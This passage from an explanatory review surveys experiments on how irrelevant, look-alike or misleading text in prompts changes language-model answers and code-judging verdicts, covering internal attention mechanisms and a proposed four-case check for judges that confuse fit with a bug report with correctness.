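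Context improved some results and worsened others, both when researchers ran tests and when they compared a review with what humans had written, so the type of score does not predict whether context will help. But how to interpret a gain depends on the score. Malaviya's judges could agree more by checking the same list, and Hu's models could match human comments better by borrowing words from the description.

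## Experiments that add text with no bearing on the question

A bug report could mislead a model judge through its content or just by making the prompt longer. Experiments that add text unrelated to the question show how much harm extra text does by itself. Most of them ask models to answer questions rather than judge work, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

### One extra sentence in a mathematics problem

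Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school mathematics problems and wrote many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The added sentence compared the ages of Jessica and Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

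When the prompt included a worked example, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every tested version of only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same subject as the problem and 80.7% when it was off-topic, such as a sentence about somebody's shoe size.

Some of the errors came from using the wrong number. In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one of the prompts, Codex assumed that Maria bought soap every 10 months and arrived at $960.

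The 95.0% figure is inflated because Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On a wider set of similar problems, Codex solved about 60%. Some of the original successes were probably lucky, and any change of wording might have made Codex fail those problems. But luck doesn't explain why on-topic sentences lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones.

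Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Without that instruction, taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

Models from the next two years still had this weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of distracting material in artificial problems and found that this material affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 experiment on models from 2026. A different test of recent models found that irrelevant text usually leaves average accuracy almost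 unchanged, but that the average conceals a lot of variation.

### Ten thousand tokens of invented words

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless text in front of benchmark questions. They made the text from random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "pufozu", and removed any strings common in English, so nothing in it could help with a question or suggest a wrong answer.

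They tested eight models on four sets of questions: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 500 questions from each set except GPQA-Diamond, from which they used 190. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. They switched the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

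Repeating each question gives a rate of correct answers, and the change in that rate shows how the added text affected that question. Zhang and colleagues summarised the changes with two measures:

- instability = the average size of the change, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss
- worst-tail degradation = the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses

The following invented results for ten questions show how the measures work:

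| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | −50 |
| 5 | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −10 |
| 6 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +30 |
| 7 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +20 |
| 8 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +10 |
| 9 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
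| 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The model gives 110 correct answers out of 200 in both conditions, so its accuracy stays at 55%. The sizes of the changes add up to 120 points, and dividing by ten questions gives an instability of 12 points. The worst 10% is question 4 alone, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Chance alone would make both measures positive. A model that gets a question right half the time might score 9 out of 20 in one batch and 11 in the next, which looks like a gain of 10 points. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments that drew both batches from the answers given without added text, then subtracted the average simulated result from the measured one. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 6.7 points and the noise was 2.1, which leaves 4.6. Worst-tail degradation fell from 36.8 points to 26.2 after the same correction.

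Using the same answers to pick the worst questions and measure their losses also exaggerates those losses. As a check, Zhang and colleagues picked the questions using half of the answers and measured the losses using the other half. gpt-5.4 lost 29.0 points on this measure, so the corrected figure of 26.2 does not seem to be inflated.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro after the correction for noise:

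| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
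| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four sets, but its worst-tail degradation was between 4.3 and 12.2 points. gpt-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, because gains on other questions offset a loss of almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. Average accuracy changed more in some other cases, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA.

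The added text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes across questions averaged 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split a single model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at an average of 0.73.

The added text was no more likely to affect answers to ambiguous questions than to clear ones. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already inconsistent, but they could change in either direction. This suggests that the added text often changes answers that were already close to changing. For example, without the added text, gpt-5.4 answered the sum 22 / 2 + 9 with "19" and then corrected itself to 20 in its explanation. With the added text, it kept 19 as its answer.

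If researchers ran each review once with a bug description and once without, this instability would probably flip some verdicts whatever the description contained. To isolate the effect of the content, they would need repeated runs and, ideally, a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length.

### More text and more reasoning

Adding even 10 tokens of invented words measurably affected results on MMLU-Pro. For gpt-5.4, the worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A model may therefore answer a question correctly after a short distraction but incorrectly after a long one, or the reverse.

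Letting the models reason before answering helped a lot. Raising gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with gpt-5.5. Raising it from medium to high did not further reduce the worst losses in either model. An instruction to think step by step also helped gpt-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a fact the model fails to recall.

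### Whether invented words change the question being answered

A model that substitutes one question for another should do correct work on the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in gpt-5.4's answers to questions on which its accuracy had changed by more than 20%. For each question, they took five pairs of answers, each matching a right answer from one condition with a wrong answer from the other, and had gpt-5.5 classify the error in each wrong answer.

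| Type of error | MMLU-Pro: introduced | MMLU-Pro: removed | GPQA: introduced | GPQA: removed | Humanity's Last Exam: introduced | Humanity's Last Exam: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem | 6.3% | 21.1% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 19.4% | 31.4% |
| Wrong fact | 7.4% | 21.1% | 26.7% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 12.9% |
| Wrong rule | 24.7% | 21.1% | 25.7% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 61.6% | 36.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 6.2% | 12.9% |

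An error counts as "introduced" if the model made it only with the added text, and as "removed" if the model made it only without that text. Wrong-problem errors were a small share of the introduced errors on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and about a fifth on Humanity's Last Exam. On all three sets, they were a larger share of the removed errors than of the introduced ones.

In one case where the added text removed an error, the question asked which vowel in a list of ten letters, some of them consonants, lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. Without the added text, gpt-5.4 chose Z, which lacks the symmetry but is not a vowel. After 10,000 tokens of invented words, it correctly chose E.

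The classification favoured the substitution account. "Wrong problem" covered any misreading of the question, including ignoring or inventing a condition, and gpt-5.5 was instructed to consider this category first, so doubtful cases were more likely to be put in it.

The added text may have increased wrong-problem errors overall on Humanity's Last Exam, although the shares alone don't show this. The published percentages fit 32 worsened and 14 improved questions, with five pairs per question, which would mean that a wrong-problem error appeared in 31 pairs and disappeared in 22. By the same estimate, these errors disappeared more often than they appeared on MMLU-Pro (20 pairs to 12) and GPQA (17 to 5).

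Irrelevant text seldom causes errors by leading the model to answer a different question. That accounted for about one in ten of the introduced errors across the three sets. In most of the others, the model worked on the right problem but made a mistake in calculation, recall or reasoning. The model could still answer the wrong question when the prompt contains a bug report, because a bug report supplies a second question, unlike a string of invented words. But given these results, if the faults a judge misses are concentrated in changes that fit the report, the extra length of the prompt is an unlikely explanation.

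More reasoning may not prevent this kind of error. At high reasoning effort, gpt-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but many of its remaining failures came from answering the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

### Unrelated text that makes sense

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed long passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 mathematics problems of Olympiad standard. The five models they tested were allowed to reason at length, but all of them reasoned less when the passages were present:

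| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

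When Rodionov and colleagues read samples of the reasoning from an easier set of problems, they found no sign that the models had misunderstood the task. The models usually wrote that the passage was irrelevant and continued. They took almost as long to reach a first answer as they did without the passage, but then did much less checking.

To confirm this, the researchers took reasoning by Qwen3-32B that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model stopped there in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop.

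Checking less does little harm on easy problems, and a closer look at two of the models found that most of the drop in performance was on medium and hard problems. When a model judges code, though, the final check may matter most. In the page-count example, a judge that has confirmed the result for 101 items still has to think of trying 100.

Unrelated text can also push verdicts in a particular direction. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge other people's behaviour and added short, unrelated emotional stories to the instructions, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. On 500 everyday situations, unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B more likely to answer "It's wrong", by over 20 percentage points compared with no story and over 15 compared with a neutral one. Pleasant stories generally made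 the models more approving. GPT-4.1 was largely unaffected, and the other three models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

This looks like a change in willingness to disapprove, the second of the three effects described at the start. The neutral stories help show that the emotional content mattered, not just the extra words. But Shaw and colleagues measured how often the verdicts changed, not whether the models became worse at distinguishing right from wrong.

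### Text that resembles the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,766 questions from eleven datasets, covering search-based questions, reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and tool use. Each question appeared alone, with random documents, with unrelated chat conversations, or with distractors that looked relevant. For the search-based questions, the relevant-looking distractors came with the original datasets. For most of the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text that shared the question's theme but did not help to answer it. A filter removed text that contained or changed the answer.

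Lee and colleagues report falls of up to 80.6%, but this is a relative fall in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single very low score can drag down. In that case, the model scored 0.8% on one of the eleven datasets. The table gives ordinary averages of the published scores instead:

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
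| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The last model in the table, which had the 80.6% fall, lost 45% of its score by this measure. Look-alike text was still the most harmful kind for all four models, though the margin was only about a point for gpt-oss-120b.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents, look-alike text cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0%, while random documents cut it only to 81.0%. On competition mathematics, look-alike text lowered Gemini's score from 87.7% to 83.2%, a slightly smaller drop than random documents caused. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues attribute that fall to random text,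 but their results table lists it under look-alike text and shows that random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%.

Models also reasoned for longer when the distractor was more similar to the question, and their accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models were checking whether the distractor was relevant. Longer distractors did not have this effect and, if anything, went with slightly shorter output, which agrees with the Shakespeare results. Models may easily dismiss a passage from a play but have to examine one on the question's own subject, which can lead them astray. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since the more similar distractors also tended to be of a different kind and may have accompanied different questions.

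Some look-alike text was probably misleading as well as irrelevant. Lee and colleagues describe the distractors for the GPQA science questions as "conflicting", and a passage that conflicts with the right answer is more like the false notes in Liu and Gao's experiment than harmless padding. Lee and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the distractors, which belongs with the discussion of measurements inside the model.

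Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested a more ordinary look-alike, a search result that lacks the answer. They used small open models called nanochat, whose training data is public, and chose questions whose answers appeared in that data. For each question, they took a 200-word extract from the highest-ranked document that did not contain the answer. Compared with giving no search result, adding the extract lowered a 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 22.6% to 19.4% on questions from Google searches, and from 16.9% to 15.4% on questions about Wikipedia passages.

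Unhelpful extracts also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained the answer. With only the passage that held the answer, the model got 49.2% of the Google questions right. Adding one unhelpful extract between that passage and the question reduced this to 44.7%, and adding four reduced it to 37.8%. The model did best when the useful passage was next to the question. Gu and colleagues did not test random text of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from similarity. A model this small is also a poor guide to the models people use as judges.

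### Training a model to find the useful part

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to protect three open models from distractors. Changing the prompt made little consistent difference. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered most of the average scores, which the researchers attribute to the models losing abilities they already had.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The model trained on questions with various combinations of distractors and hints, and the simplest version rewarded it for a correct final answer. Lee and colleagues then added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward. To earn it, the model had to use a marked part of its reasoning to quote or paraphrase the helpful information, which another model checked against a reference. They wanted to avoid rewarding answers that were right by luck or from memory.

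The table again gives ordinary averages of the eleven published scores, this time with look-alike text in the prompt:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. The second reward added only 2 to 3 points for each of the three models. With random documents, Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain of 55.4% for Qwen3-4B, but the average used to calculate that figure does not match the eleven scores in its row. Averaging those scores by their method gives a gain of about 25%.

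This training would not obviously help a judge that checks whether a change fits the bug report. The report is useful information, so a model could earn the second reward by quoting it accurately without considering any input that the report leaves out.

### Similarity is not the whole explanation

The results of Shi and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues mostly fit a pattern in which irrelevant text does more harm the more it resembles the question, but a test by Zhang and colleagues does not. Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of irrelevant text on gpt-5.4: invented words, random tokens from real vocabulary, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same set.

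The conversation looked most like the task and caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The invented words caused the largest losses on MMLU-Pro and the smallest on SimpleQA, even though they looked least like the task. Different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, and the average correlation between their effects on MMLU-Pro was 0.37.

Part of the harm therefore seems to depend on which of a model's answers are fragile, since almost any added text can change those. Text that resembles the question can do further harm by giving the model a wrong number to use or a false lead to follow. A bug report could affect a judge in both ways, even if the judge answers the right question.

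## Measurements of what happens inside the model

Counting verdicts under different prompts shows that extra text changes a model's answers. To find out how, some researchers also record and alter the numbers that a model computes before it answers, which usually requires an open model.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. It updates the hidden states in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into each token's hidden state. A head scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information it takes from each. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state. Text elsewhere in the prompt can therefore affect the answer by adding information to that hidden state or by taking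 attention weight away from other text.

Lee and colleagues measured attention to look-alike distractors, but a large attention weight on some text does not prove that the text caused the answer. Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Heads that let irrelevant text interfere

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put different sentences before questions such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured the change in the raw score that the model gave to the right answer:

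| Class of context | What the added text says | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | Names Berlin as the German capital | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (states a wrong answer) | Names Munich instead | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact) | Gives the French capital | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random | Only the word "calculator" | −0.2 |

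The irrelevant sentence lowers the score for Berlin even though it contains no rival answer. On average, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's score by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five open models studied (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL) and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers found that the irrelevant sentence left the model's information about Germany almost unchanged. Some attention heads copied words from the sentence to the last position, but the heads that locate answers gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention. The researchers then replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with its output from a run without the sentence. In the four affected models, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost score but also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of golden context, so it was not selective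 enough to be useful.

To find the individual heads involved, they gave each head a score:

intrusion score = average over questions of (attention to the irrelevant text × loss of support for the right answer)

The loss of support is how much the head's direct contribution to the right answer's score falls when the text is added, or zero if the contribution rises. For example, if a head gives 40% of its attention to the sentence and its contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.0, it scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on that question.

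Kukreja and colleagues used one set of questions to choose the highest-scoring heads, called intrusion heads, and another set to study them. The part of the heads' output that came from the irrelevant sentence promoted words like "computers" but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. Support for the right answer fell because the heads passed on less from the rest of the prompt, mainly from the question. The drop was 2.95 for a group of twenty heads in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.06 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral.

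### Blocking the intrusion heads

The researchers then blocked about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when producing the answer. They left out heads that are good at retrieving answers from helpful text. They tested the block on four tasks, using the models other than GPT-2 XL, and compared it with restoring the whole hidden state at the last position from a run without the distracting text:

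| Task | Distracting text | Lost accuracy recovered by blocking about ten heads | Lost accuracy recovered by restoring the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Other Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Other abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |

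Restoring the hidden state shows that nearly all the damage passes through the last position. It is not a practical remedy, because it requires a clean copy of the prompt.

The gains from blocking heads were uneven. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. With two extra abstracts on PubMedQA, blocking them changed nothing in three of the four models. The PubMedQA average falls to 45.3% if it includes only the conditions in which the researchers tried every intervention.

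This is good evidence about one cause of distraction in small models that have not been trained to follow instructions. It is weaker evidence about judges of code, which the study did not test. A bug report about 101 items is true, relevant and incomplete, so it fits none of the five classes. Blocking attention to the report could also remove information the judge needs. When golden and irrelevant sentences appeared together, blocking attention to both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

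### One strong competitor or many weak ones

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, explain distraction as a competition for attention. Suppose the useful evidence has an attention score of *s* and the *N* distractors have scores *z*₁ to *z*ₙ. The evidence then receives this share of the attention:

weight = e^(*s*/τ) / (e^(*s*/τ) + e^(*z*₁/τ) + … + e^(*z*ₙ/τ))

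The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, evidence that scores 4 gets 52% of the attention when there are fifty distractors that score 0. Adding fifty more of these distractors reduces its share to 35%. Instead adding just one distractor that also scores 4 reduces it to 34%.

Ghaffari and colleagues assume that the evidence never scores above γ, and that the distractors' scores vary independently around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model needs to give the evidence a weight of at least ρ to use it, and otherwise its accuracy is at most *a*₀. One distractor can push the evidence below ρ by scoring above *b* = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ). This gives an upper limit on accuracy:

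accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) × Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*

Φ(*b*/σ) is the chance that one distractor scores below *b*, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* do. If *b* is three standard deviations and *a*₀ is zero, the limit is 93% for 50 distractors and 26% for 1,000. *N* counts only distractors that could realistically compete with the evidence, so a long passage of unrelated text may add little to *N*.

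The formula drastically simplifies the model by treating it as a single attention operation. In two open models, the measured attention did not follow the assumed bell curve, but the highest distractor scores were mostly close to the predicted size.

### The decoy test

To test the idea, the researchers hid a sentence containing a secret code among other sentences and asked for the code. Up to 400 sentences of ordinary filler left accuracy at 100%. They then fixed the number of distractors at fifty and replaced some of them with decoys that repeated the true sentence but gave a different number. They ran 15 trials at each point, apparently on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The last column shows the accuracy of picking at random among the true code and the decoys:

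| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Correct answers | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 of 15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 of 15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2 of 15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A single decoy did more harm than hundreds of unrelated sentences. But if the decoys differed from the true sentence only in the number, even a perfect reader would have had to guess which code was right. The results are close to what guessing would produce. A score of 10 out of 15 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The researchers also did not measure attention in this test, so the test is weak evidence for their explanation.

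In another of their tests, which had only one right answer, models had to find a fictional character's castle among 300 records. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% when the other records were unrelated and 88.9% when they used the same sentence pattern for other characters. When those characters also shared the right character's surname, it scored 100% again. Similar wording can therefore lower accuracy, but the most similar records do not always lower it the most. The drop to 88.9% came from only four errors in 36 usable replies.

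GPT-4.1 made fewer mistakes on this test. It cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong, so finding the right evidence was evidently not enough to answer correctly.

### Supplied text against stored knowledge

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) studied how models answer when a prompt contradicts something they have learned. They did not examine the models' internals, but their results help show how much a model relies on the text it is given.

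Researchers first found claims that each of six models supported consistently. Each model then read a passage that agreed with its view, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage blamed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, on an alien dance party. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but they lowered performance on tasks that required knowledge.

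When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its own knowledge. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with a matching passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted what it knew. Neither instruction fully kept the other source from affecting its answers. Repeating the passage made models rely on it more, often at least as much as adding reasons to believe it did.

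Sun and colleagues also checked how well GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a reference. On 50 examples, its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. In one case, the reference answer was that a toothache can be treated at home. The response gave the same answer but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

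The researchers conclude that the judge's own knowledge overrode the reference, as in the experiments with swapped reference answers. GPT-4o seems to have judged whether the advice was good instead of whether it matched the reference. That looks like question substitution, but it is one example, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to approve motor oil. The researchers also suggest that the problem could be worse in stronger models. However, they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and swapped references barely affected GPT-5.

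### Correct information behind a wrong verdict

The first two studies concern distraction, and the third concerns reliance on supplied text. None of them shows a model representing one question and answering another. Research on the internals of models used as judges comes closer to showing this.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open judges on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer was the worse one. The judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to predict the human choice. The probe was right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. So a judge can give a wrong verdict even when its hidden states contain the relevant information. But the probe had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time,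 which is closer to reviewing a single code change. The study also doesn't show whether the judges used the information that the probe found.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that surface cues can act through identifiable changes in a judge model's hidden state. A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" shifted the hidden state in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift lowered the judge's scores even without the note, and subtracting it brought the scores back up when the note was present. Random shifts of the same size had much less effect. The cues were about authors, reviewers and style, so this work does not show that a bug description acts in the same way.

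In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) gave two models a problem description and a program and asked whether the program was correct. They predicted separately whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict was correct. The distinction matters because a probe meant to detect correctness can detect the model's verdict instead. In their data, though, a program counts as faulty if it fails its own task, so correctness and fit with the description again coincide.

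A correctness signal that works on one task can also fail on another. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built a signal from pairs of programs that differed only in a small bug. On one benchmark, it separated such pairs accurately but did not transfer to ranking complete solutions written by models.

### How to tell the explanations apart

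Question substitution is only one possible reason for a judge to approve `total // size + 1` after reading the report about 101 items. The judge might instead take the report's inclusion as a sign to use it, and so interpret "Is this change correct?" as "Does this change fix the reported bug?" That could be a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous request, since people often include a document because they want the reader to rely on it.

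The behaviour could also be a habit from training, since a model trained to fix reported issues may have learned that resolving the issue counts as success. Or the report might distract the judge from trying 100 items. The experiments above do not test these explanations against each other.

A better experiment would use changes in which fit and correctness vary independently, as in the four page-count examples. Researchers would train one probe for each property, then copy the fit signal from one change into the hidden state for another and see whether the verdict changed. They would do the same with the correctness signal. The explanations predict different results:

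| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Question substitution | The correctness signal remains accurate, but the fit signal controls the verdict, even when the prompt clearly asks about behaviour beyond the report |
| The report taken as a cue | The fit signal controls the verdict until the prompt says that the report is only background |
| A habit from training | The fit signal has more influence after training on issue-fixing tasks than in the same model before it |
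| Distraction | The correctness signal weakens, and irrelevant text of the same length weakens it too |

More than one of these explanations could be true, since training on issues might teach a model to treat a report as a cue. To test for a habit learned in training, researchers would need saved versions of one model from before and after that training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a similar method, moving internal states between versions of a model to study how later training changes the way the model uses information it already represents.

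The comparison would also need to control for length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. A probe could seem to detect the effect of a bug report when it was only detecting a longer prompt. Even a successful swap would be limited evidence, because an altered hidden state can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use, as Campos and colleagues note.

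## Tests of remedies, and how to check a judge

Copying signals between hidden states requires an open model. A team that sees only a judge's verdicts can still find out which question the judge is answering by testing it on all four kinds of case from the page-count example.

### The four-case check

The check has three steps:

1. Collect code changes of all four kinds: those that fit their description and are correct, fit but are incorrect, are correct but don't fit, and are neither. Use thorough tests or expert review to settle correctness, and decide fit separately.
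2. Give the judge each change with its description and ask whether the code is correct, including behaviour the description doesn't mention. Record the share of each group that it accepts.
3. Repeat the test with the same changes and the same question, but without the descriptions.

Suppose the second step gives these acceptance rates (all the numbers in this check are invented):

| | Fits the description | Doesn't fit |
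|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 50% |
| Incorrect | 60% | 10% |

The judge accepts correct changes more often than incorrect ones, by 36 points among changes that fit and 40 points among changes that don't. The average effect of correctness is therefore (36 + 40) / 2 = 38 points. The average effect of fit is ((96 − 50) + (60 − 10)) / 2 = 48 points, so both properties affect the verdict, but fit affects it more.

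When the four groups are the same size, the effect of correctness equals discrimination. This judge flags 65% of the incorrect changes and 27% of the correct ones, so its discrimination is 0.38. If the test had included only the 96% and 10% groups, its discrimination would have been 0.86, and the test would not have revealed the problem.

The run without descriptions shows how much of the effect of fit comes from the text. The first row below is that run, and the others show what the run with descriptions might look like under different explanations:

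| Run | Fits, correct | Fits, incorrect | Doesn't fit, correct | Doesn't fit, incorrect | Effect of correctness | Effect of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without descriptions | 80% | 30% | 76% | 22% | 52 | 6 |
| With descriptions: question substitution | 96% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 38 | 48 |
| With descriptions: less willing to flag | 90% | 42% | 86% | 34% | 50 | 6 |
| With descriptions: distraction | 70% | 46% | 66% | 42% | 24 | 4 |

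Under substitution, the description raises acceptance of changes that fit it and lowers acceptance of changes that don't. Overall acceptance rises only from 52% to 54%, so a team that tracked only that rate would probably miss the shift. If the judge just becomes less willing to flag code, acceptance rises by about the same amount in all four groups, and the effects of correctness and fit don't change. Shahriar and colleagues found nearly this pattern with their reassuring and alarming prompts. Distraction weakens the effect of correctness without strengthening the effect of fit.

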